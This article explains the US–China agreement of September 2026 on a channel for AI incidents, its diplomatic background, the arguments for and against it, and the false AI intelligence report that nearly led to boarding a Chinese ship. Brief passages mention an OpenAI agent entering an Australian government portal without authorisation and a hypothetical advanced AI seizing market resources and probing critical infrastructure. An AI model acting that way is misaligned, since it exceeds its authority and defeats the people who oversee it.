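# The US–China Hotline for AI Incidents

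## What the two governments agreed, and the talks that led to it

The US–China AI hotline is a planned line of communication that the United States and China would use to alert each other to serious incidents involving artificial intelligence. The two governments agreed to create it, and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Most of what they have published about the hotline is one sentence in each government's summary of that visit.

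The two governments reached the agreement in two steps, five days apart. On Sunday 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York and agreed to hold further talks about a hotline. Kahn (2026) described this first step for Fortune two days later in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, asking who would answer the call and doubting that a call could do much about an AI system that had escaped control. The article predates the second step, late on Friday 25 September, when the White House announced that the two countries would establish the channel. Beijing published a matching text the next day.

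In diplomacy, a hotline is a link that two governments set up before a crisis so that officials do not have to improvise one during it. Each side knows where a message will arrive and who is responsible for reading it. A hotline need not be a telephone. The Washington–Moscow link of 1963 began with teleprinters. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened the new channel to this Cold War "red telephone". In their summaries of the visit, Washington and Beijing both wrote of a "bilateral communication channel", which could mean anything from a secure line with duty officers on shift all night to an agreed pair of email addresses.

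The two governments have published no shared definition of an AI incident. In ordinary use the phrase means an event in which an AI system does harm, or nearly does, because it made a mistake, was misused, or acted against its operators' intentions. If the operators also cannot readily stop the system, people call the event a loss of control. In one case from 2026, Kahn retold a CNN report that US forces had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because of a false AI-generated intelligence report. In June of that year an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) listed this case among the reasons for public alarm before the summit. A single channel for AI incidents would have to handle both events that an armed force would learn of first, like the near-interception,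 and events that a company or the victim would more likely learn of first, like the portal breach.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model typically loses this status within about a year. Much of the worry behind the channel is about these models, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them.

### The New York talks and the summit

The meeting on 20 September was a trade negotiation to which the two sides had added AI. It took place at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported the American view that the meeting was successful. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the Chinese account, describing the exchanges as part of "consultations on economic and trade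 issues" and calling them candid, in-depth and constructive. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) presented the meeting as groundwork for possible agreements at the summit.

The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two governments agreed to keep discussing it. Bessent presented this as worthwhile in itself, telling reporters that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers was very important (quoted by Kahn).

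There were decent reasons to expect nothing more that week. Kahn cited a colleague's 15 September article on why the two leaders were unlikely to agree to slow AI development or adopt a common framework for controlling it. The public rhetoric had also been sour. Trump had dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while China's leadership and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, of fearmongering to give the United States the advantage. The tone softened when the two leaders met on Thursday 24 September and Xi told Trump that their countries could continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

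Even so, the result quickly made informed observers' accounts out of date. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, for the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. This fairly described the public record that afternoon, because the White House did not release its fact sheet until shortly before midnight.

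### The two texts compared

Governments usually publish their own summaries of a meeting, called readouts, and the differences between them can show where an agreement is weak. The American readout is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published China's readout in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It numbers the eight results, and AI is seventh, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

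| Point | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
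| The line itself | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention among the eight items |

The sentences match so closely that the two teams almost certainly worked from a common draft, which makes the remaining differences more interesting.

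The most visible difference, and probably the least important, is between the terms "SI" and "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the line it wants would not be limited to the hypothetical systems far surpassing human beings that researchers call by nearly the same name. It is unclear whether China accepted the term. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout its announcement of the deal. This hardly matters for how a hotline would work, but it shows that the two governments were describing the same conversation differently within a day of its end.

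Nobody seems to have treated the American phrase "by November" as different from "in November", although read strictly it set a deadline that would have allowed a meeting in October and made one on 30 November late. The Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) gave November as the month of the dialogue.

Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, presumably the New York talks. On 24 September, according to a Chinese state television headline, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but officials from both countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under a different US administration and with diplomats in the lead.

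According to the American text, the two countries have "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. Neither government claimed in September that the channel existed or gave a date by which it would.

The readouts also omit a limit from Bessent's New York proposal, which concerned incidents that threaten national security. They refer to SI incidents, or AI incidents, without qualification. The negotiators may have widened the channel's scope deliberately, but given five days of drafting, it is at least as likely that they left the scope for later.

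The two governments also left most other details for later. Stan pointed out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz added that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be before anyone used the channel, and what sort of notice each side would give the other. Neither government named an office to send or receive messages, set a time limit for sending an alert, or described what the recipient should do with it. The Associated Press called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details", and the American text is no more detailed on AI.

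Haste explains at least part of this. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to Chinese state media, previewed the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been extremely short and that the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. If so, the September sentence was a placeholder. Yuyuan Tantian also argued that the mechanism could not remain a verbal understanding, and that the two sides still had to decide which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what would happen if one failed to report.

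Even an agreed text with little detail can be useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's attention to working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations "more durable and institutionalized". Such measures included the AI channel and a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

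In the days after the summit, the two governments gave their publics different accounts of what the dialogue was for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking with the United States through the AI dialogue. In the same statement, reported in Xinhua's Japanese-language *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre. A narrow incident line is compatible with both positions, but a dialogue that grew much beyond it would fairly soon run into the disagreement over global governance.

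### Earlier talks, 2023 to 2026

Almost three years earlier, in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and the two governments recognised that the risks and opportunities of AI called for formal bilateral talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first official dialogue on AI.

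The Americans publicly called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article. The article counted it as progress that the two sides had sat down calmly at all. But diplomats use "candid" when they have disagreed, and Sandia judged the outcomes modest. By some accounts, the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns as theoretical.

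The make-up of the delegations was part of the problem. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, two officials led the American side: the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, so the American technology officials were meeting a team led by officials responsible for relations with America. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also links the stalling of the Geneva meeting to who attended, and recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts next time. If the Chinese side did treat the risks as hypothetical,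 a shortage of people able to discuss them in detail would help explain why, though American suspicion and Chinese resentment over technology controls would have made the meeting difficult anyway.

Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official, met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing in late August 2024. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported at the time that the Chinese press release on the meeting pointed to a second round of AI talks. No second round took place before Biden left office.

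In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement covers only the decision to use a weapon, though people sometimes paraphrase it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Each side remains free to use AI in the systems that detect an attack or advise a commander, where a mistaken output could strongly influence a human decision. The statement also required little of either government in practice, since each could honour it without ever contacting the other, whereas a hotline works only if both sides keep it running.

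Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's envoy position survived the change of administration in January 2025. Asia Society attributes the channel's loss mainly to how it was staffed. The incoming team could have revived it. A Los Angeles Times account, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), quotes a person who urged the team to do so during the handover and who found its view of AI "far more laissez-faire", with little interest in the dialogue. This history matters for the new channel because both governments appear to have started the Geneva dialogue in good faith, yet it lasted only one meeting.

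The timing suggests that an AI model changed the administration's mind. In spring 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a frontier model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior US official told reporters that the White House was looking to create a channel for AI like those the two countries already have in many other areas. It makes sense that a model of this kind would succeed where the Geneva delegation had failed. A government can treat the prospect of a runaway system as speculation, but a tool that breaks into computer networks is a security problem for any country that runs them, whoever built the tool.

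The Beijing summit produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither government publicly announced a hotline at the time. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun said in a brief statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), that the two heads of state had agreed to the talks. Guo spoke of promoting the technology's development and improving its governance, and did not mention incidents or alerts. Four months later, the two governments announced in separate texts that they would set up the emergency line that American officials had suggested before the trip.

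Responsibility for AI had meanwhile moved to trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of the Beijing summit, noted that diplomats and technology officials had handled AI in 2024, whereas, according to Reuters, trade negotiators on both sides now did most of the coordination. It attributed the change to the trade teams' frequent meetings and comparatively stable channel. It also predicted that AI talks led by these teams would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Its point about the channel held up well. The trade negotiators achieved in one week of September what the diplomats had not managed in 2024. The drawback is that AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs and chip restrictions, and either side may be tempted to trade one for another.

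Preparations through the summer were slow. In July Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, wrote that Bessent would lead the US delegation to talks in September, but that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) added that the talks would take place before Xi's visit. On 3 September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writing from Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Four days later a reporter asked Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about rumours of talks within weeks. Mao said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, as Shao and Feng (2026) reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.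 Less than two weeks later, Bessent and He met in New York.

### Implementation by early December 2026

No source found as of early December 2026 reports that the November round of the dialogue took place or that the channel is operating. The latest source found on relations between the two countries, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), is dated 20 November and focuses on new US curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal.

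In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as yet to come and noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed there on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. This report is unconfirmed and comes from an aggregator, so it is weak evidence for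 such a major agreement, but it is reason enough not to claim that Shenzhen produced nothing on AI.

One or both governments may also regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised "next exchange", in which case no separate round was needed. The lack of reports does not prove that officials did not meet, since they also kept their discussions before the May summit quiet.

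## The case for a hotline: keeping an accident from looking like an attack

The main argument for the channel is that it could prevent escalation, in which two rivals answer each other's moves with stronger ones until an incident becomes a conflict. Supporters imagine an AI system in one country doing something that nobody there intended. Officials in the other country take it for a hostile act and believe they have little time to respond. Then a source they trust tells them over the channel that it was an accident, and they hold back.

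A hotline can be worth having even if this sequence is unlikely. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, call a voluntary line one of the cheapest tools either government has for managing AI's risks. If the line made war between two nuclear powers even slightly less likely, it would easily be worth the cost of a secure connection and a duty roster. But a message can help only if every step in the chain works, and some steps are less reliable than others.

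### What has to be true for a message to help

By late 2026, there is little doubt that AI systems do things their operators did not intend. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. The supporters' argument also requires the owner to notice, which is less certain. A government cannot warn anyone about a malfunction it has neither detected nor heard about from the company involved. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, and that a government's limited knowledge of incidents in its own country could cause confusion between the two governments. They would still set up the hotline now, because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop.

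The other side may then misread the accident. According to an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, officials may take an unintended output for a strategic signal where trust is low, so that "what is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent." To make this mistake, the other side must see the act and trace it to the right country, but be unable to see the fault behind it. That is plausible for a drone with known markings. It is less plausible for a cyberattack, where the victim may not know who is responsible. If the victim does not know, an honest message would have to start by admitting responsibility, and the sender might prefer to say nothing.

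Supporters also assume that time is short. A hotline is most useful for events that unfold over minutes, hours or perhaps a day or two. No official can intervene if machines respond to each other within seconds, and embassies can deal with a crisis that gives the two sides a week to respond. Many plausible incidents fall between these extremes, because people still make most decisions about retaliation. One reassuring message might not be enough, however, because the danger may recur during the response. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* points out that if a military responds to an AI-triggered crisis with AI-enabled weapons of its own, those weapons create another opportunity for failure.

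The hardest step is getting the recipient to believe the message, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect Washington to report a real accident nine times in ten. If they expect it to claim an accident just as often after an attack, they learn nothing from the message. If they expect that lie after only one attack in ten, the message raises their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 90%.

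These numbers are invented, but the logic applies to real cases. How much a message should change the recipient's mind depends on how much more often an honest sender would send it than a dishonest one. Details the recipient can check, such as the position and type of a stray drone, widen that difference, as does a record of earlier messages that turned out to be true. Supporters rarely discuss how a hotline also changes the meaning of silence. In the second version of the example, silence would lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident to 10%. Once Beijing expects to hear about accidents, it will treat silence as stronger evidence that there wasn't one, even if nobody in Washington has noticed the accident yet.

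### Ruhl's proposal of 2024

The idea of a US–China hotline for AI is older than the Trump administration's interest in it. A few weeks after the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024), who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, published *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* in the online journal Lawfare. Ruhl proposed a hotline covering both military and civilian AI or, alternatively, an explicit agreement between the two countries to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines.

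In Ruhl's military scenario, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military may then want to tell the Chinese armed forces that the machine's behavior is unintended. This scenario fits the escalation argument very closely. The operator would probably notice the lost connection quickly, and the Chinese side could see the machine for itself. The message would also be easy to write, because it need not explain the fault, which the Americans might not understand yet, or reveal anything secret about the system. The main weakness is that the Chinese side might not believe the message, especially if the machine has already damaged something.

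In the civilian scenario, a company in a third country has trained a highly advanced AI system, which begins accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to avert a catastrophe together. Here neither government owns the system, and the caller is asking for help rather than explaining an accident. A call might still prevent a misreading, since each government could easily blame the other for the intrusions until it learned their source. But most of the benefit Ruhl hopes for would depend on the two countries being able to stop the system, which is a separate and much harder problem.

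Ruhl wanted a written agreement to go with the line. The model was the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and to give warning of certain planned missile launches. An AI version could oblige each country to announce major training runs (the long computations that produce new models) and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. This would require far more disclosure than accident reporting, which usually explains something the other side can already see. Announcing a training run tells a competitor something it might not otherwise have known.

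Ruhl had some evidence for judging the hotline politically feasible. The National Security Commission on AI, an official American body, had suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had pointed to the same agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States. A think-tank study had worked out the American suggestion in more detail, though Ruhl disclosed that the fund had paid for it. Ruhl was right about feasibility, as both governments agreed to set up a line two years later. Ruhl also warned that the line would help only if both countries used it.

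### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Nearly everyone who argues for an AI hotline cites the one between Moscow and Washington. The two governments agreed on it in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when a dispute over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought them close to war. During the crisis they relied on ordinary diplomatic communications, which were alarmingly slow. Ruhl quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that the embassy handed its telegrams to a Western Union runner and could only pray that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

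The teleprinter link of 1963 carried enciphered text along a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and the other translated. Text suited a crisis because it gave the recipient an exact record to study, and no one could mishear a word or misjudge a tone of voice. Operators sent test messages every hour, so both sides would soon know if the circuit had failed.

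The leaders first used the line in earnest during the Six Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. One exchange that week closely resembles what supporters of an AI hotline have in mind. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders might have taken them for the start of an American intervention against Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson therefore used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what had happened and why the aircraft were flying. Kosygin replied that Moscow had passed the message on to Egypt's president.

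Ruhl also lists the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the crises in which leaders used the line. That is a poor precedent for an AI hotline, because Washington knew the invasion was deliberate and there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

It is hard to establish how much the hotline helped overall. A writer in *War on the Rocks*, an American national security journal, says that the two powers used it dozens of times and that such channels were critical to preventing escalation. Frequent use is decent evidence that both governments found the line worth having, but much weaker evidence that it prevented a war. Ruhl more carefully notes that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can rerun the Cold War without a hotline for comparison. Even without the hotline message in the *Liberty* case, Soviet commanders might have watched the aircraft and done nothing. The evidence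 supports the modest claim that the line gave leaders a quick way to explain themselves, and that a president used it at least once to keep a military movement from being misread.

### A habit of talking

On the last day of the September 2026 summit, Kelly and colleagues argued at the Institute for Security and Technology that Washington and Beijing needed a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Such a habit would help at the weakest step in the escalation argument, where officials must judge whether to believe a message. Officials who have exchanged routine messages for two years have some basis for judging an alarming one. They know who usually writes and what a normal fault report looks like, and they may remember whether the last one was accurate. If the first message on a line says that an apparent attack was an accident, its readers have none of this to go on.

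Elmgren and Koh therefore want the two governments to keep the line in working order through regular exchanges of technical information outside emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a similar lesson from existing US–China talks, including those between the two militaries on maritime safety. They think such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both papers and also travelled to China with Steve Kelly in April 2026 to make the American case on loss of control, a trip described in Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*. The agreement between the papers should therefore count for less than it would if they came from people working separately.

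There is better evidence that both governments think a hotline would serve their own interests. Elmgren and Koh report that China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics since last year, and Xi has spoken of technological loss of control as a concern. Elmgren and Koh think a roughly equal sense of danger is the best protection against either side demanding concessions for taking part. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that mutual interest has sustained the institution's long-running unofficial talks with Chinese experts without much mutual trust. It adds that both governments have recognised that AI could make unintended escalation more likely. So a hotline may not need friendly relations to get started, but it still needs some trust to work, because a recipient who shares the sender's fear of war can still think the sender is lying.

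Support in Washington extends beyond the administration. On 7 October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for a secure channel with Beijing modelled on the Moscow line. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reported that the channel would let the two countries communicate quickly after a major AI malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system, or another serious incident that threatened either country's security. The White House had announced the agreement with China less than two weeks earlier, so Cantwell's proposal added little on its own.

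The channel is part of Cantwell's six-point framework for regulating AI. Developers of the most capable systems would have to pass independent safety audits before releasing them, and government and outside experts would continue testing them. Companies would also have to report serious failures to Washington, so that officials could warn Beijing about accidents they might otherwise not know about. The framework also calls for coordinated export controls to keep advanced American AI from adversaries, so Cantwell evidently sees no conflict between competing with China and being able to warn it. Congress has not enacted these proposals.

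### The Chinese ship

The near-interception of the Chinese ship is the closest thing to a real test case. It happened in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it in their CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, two days before the New York talks.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders who were used to relying on reports in that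 format began planning to intercept the ship.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

This account rests on CNN's anonymous sources, who did not all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the key passages. Four people described the plan to intercept, but only two mentioned armed personnel preparing to board and only two mentioned aircraft. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial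 product or a government system. Kahn wrote that the supposed components were bound for Iran, but *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) in The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify a destination. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The basic story is credible because four sources agreed on it, but how close the two countries came to fighting is unknown.

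Kahn used the case to illustrate how a hotline might keep an AI error from turning into a war. Whether the hotline would have helped depends on when someone called. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

| Moment | What American officials believed | Could a call have helped? | Would Washington have wanted to make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst circulates the report | The report is sound | No, because nobody knew of an error | No |
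| Commanders plan the interception | The ship is carrying nuclear weapons components | Possibly, if they had asked about the cargo | Probably not, for fear of warning the smugglers |
| Aircraft are in the air | The same, until the late check | Yes, if China had noticed and called to ask why | China would have been the likelier caller |
| Officials find the error and stop | The report is false | Only if China had already noticed the preparations | Probably not, because of the embarrassment |
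| Officials find the error after boarding | The report is false and US forces are on a Chinese ship | Yes, more than at any other point | Probably, because China would already know of the boarding |

This case only loosely fits the chain of events that supporters describe, in which one country's AI system acts and the other country misreads the act. Here, the Americans' own AI led them to misread China. At the critical stage, they did not know they had an AI incident. They thought they had caught a ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapon, so they had no reason to use a hotline for AI incidents.

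Asking Beijing about the cargo might have been the most useful call, but it was also the one Washington had least reason to make. If the report had been correct, the question would have given the smugglers time to change course or dump the cargo. American officials would also have had little reason to believe a Chinese denial, because they would have expected one whether or not the components were on board. China could have made a denial more convincing by offering an inspection in port, but Washington would have had to be willing to wait for it.

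The incentives would have changed once American forces were aboard. Beijing would then have known about the operation and been trying to work out whether the United States meant to start seizing Chinese shipping. Washington would have had a strong reason to explain quickly, before Chinese forces responded. But an honest account would have meant admitting that a chatbot had misled the US military, and perhaps hinting at the classified intercepts behind the report. Washington would probably have called anyway, because the alternative explanations were worse.

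Beijing might not have believed the explanation. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Washington apologised and said its intelligence officers had identified the wrong building. The Chinese government did not find this credible, and many people in China still think the attack was deliberate. Blaming a chatbot would be a similar excuse. It might be easier to believe now that officials everywhere have seen chatbots make mistakes, and an American offer to share the faulty report would help, but the Belgrade precedent is discouraging.

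An internal check prevented the confrontation, but this seems to have been partly luck. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. The United States could, without asking China, require someone to confirm any AI-generated finding before commanders act on it. That rule would have done more in this case than a hotline, which would be for cases where the internal check came too late.

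### Whether leaders could simply telephone each other

The US and China already have two publicly known crisis lines, a hotline between the capitals that dates from 1998 and a defence telephone link added in 2008. Trump and Xi also met in May and September 2026, so it is reasonable to ask why their governments need a third line.

Elmgren and Koh point out that officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on the defence link. The link would therefore have been useless on the morning of a boarding. A call between presidents can also take time to arrange, and it turns a technical fault into a political event that both leaders may have to explain in public. For a stray drone, a message between two duty officers would be faster and far less awkward.

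Elmgren and Koh are also concerned that existing lines lack people with the expertise to describe what an AI system has done, or to judge whether the other side's description makes sense. The two governments also have no agreed procedures for AI incidents to fall back on. This matters most for complicated incidents, such as an AI system spreading through computer networks in several countries, and less for a drone that has wandered off course, which any naval officer could understand.

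The best recent evidence that a call can calm a US–China crisis comes from an existing line. In autumn 2020, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise US attack. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, promising to call ahead if the United States were going to attack. No AI specialist took part. But the scare developed slowly enough for officials to arrange a conversation, and Milley already knew what the United States intended when he called. Officials might not have that time or knowledge in an AI incident.

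A new line would inherit some of the old ones' problems, especially China's habit of not answering American calls in a crisis. The objection is therefore a serious argument against building separate equipment, and Ruhl's original proposal allowed for using the existing lines. It is a much weaker argument against the rest of what supporters want. They want the two governments to agree in advance on who may send a warning about an AI system without waiting for a president's approval, and on who will be able to understand it when it arrives.

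## The doubt that the call would be answered

Sceptics of the AI hotline doubt that China would answer. Washington and Beijing have had emergency lines since 1998, yet in several crises American officials have waited hours or days for anyone in Beijing to talk to them. An AI hotline that went unanswered could be worse than none if officials in Washington had relied on it and made no other plan.

### The existing lines

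In April 1998 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. Talks on it had begun after a military confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the fullest recent statement of the sceptics' case, treats this as part of a pattern in which China tends to cut contact during a crisis and negotiate new channels afterwards.

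The defence line took longer to set up. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, and China agreed in February 2008, three months after refusing to let US Navy ships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. The two militaries added video in 2015. A separate hotline on cybercrime followed in 2016. It is closer to AI in subject than the other two lines, but there is little public evidence of how well it has worked.

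According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, published after the balloon incident of February 2023, one government uses the defence link by sending the other a request for a call or videoconference between senior officials, who then talk over encrypted lines. The other side has 48 hours or more to respond. Nothing in the agreement stops the officials from talking at once, so Beijing may insist on the 48 hours' notice that Elmgren and Koh complain of, but it doesn't have to.

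In Beijing, a staff member takes the call first. David Sedney, who negotiated the link as a Pentagon official, told Fortune that these staffers answered test calls and thanked the Americans for Chinese holiday greetings. If the Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staffers promised to check and call back as soon as the leadership was ready, but Sedney said "nothing would happen."

The equipment works, so a better telephone would not help. The staffers evidently cannot connect a sensitive call on their own authority. It is not publicly clear who above them can refuse a request before it reaches the defence minister, and US officials may be unable to tell whether the minister refused a call or a nervous subordinate never passed on the message.

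### Seven crises

Freeman and McFarland list most of the cases in the table below. The 2009 case comes from Fortune.

| Date | Event | What American officials tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador rings the foreign ministry | The ministry responds after about 12 hours |
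| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The US military rings the Chinese military | Nobody picks up; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | American sailors radio the Chinese ship | The Chinese crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | The Chinese military fears a surprise US attack | General Mark Milley uses the defence link | Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
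| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, try to reach their counterparts | Neither succeeds |
| 2023 | A US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin asks for a call on the defence link | China's defence minister declines |

The Belgrade case is the most discouraging for supporters of an AI hotline. When the bombs fell on 7 May 1999, the two presidents had had their own line for about a year. Clinton wanted to call to say that the attack had been a mistake, which is how supporters hope an AI hotline would be used. Jiang refused to talk for days and suspended contacts between the two militaries. Crowds were stoning the US embassy in Beijing, and if Jiang had taken the call at once, he might have seemed to accept the American excuse. A leader could face the same pressure after an AI accident that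 killed people.

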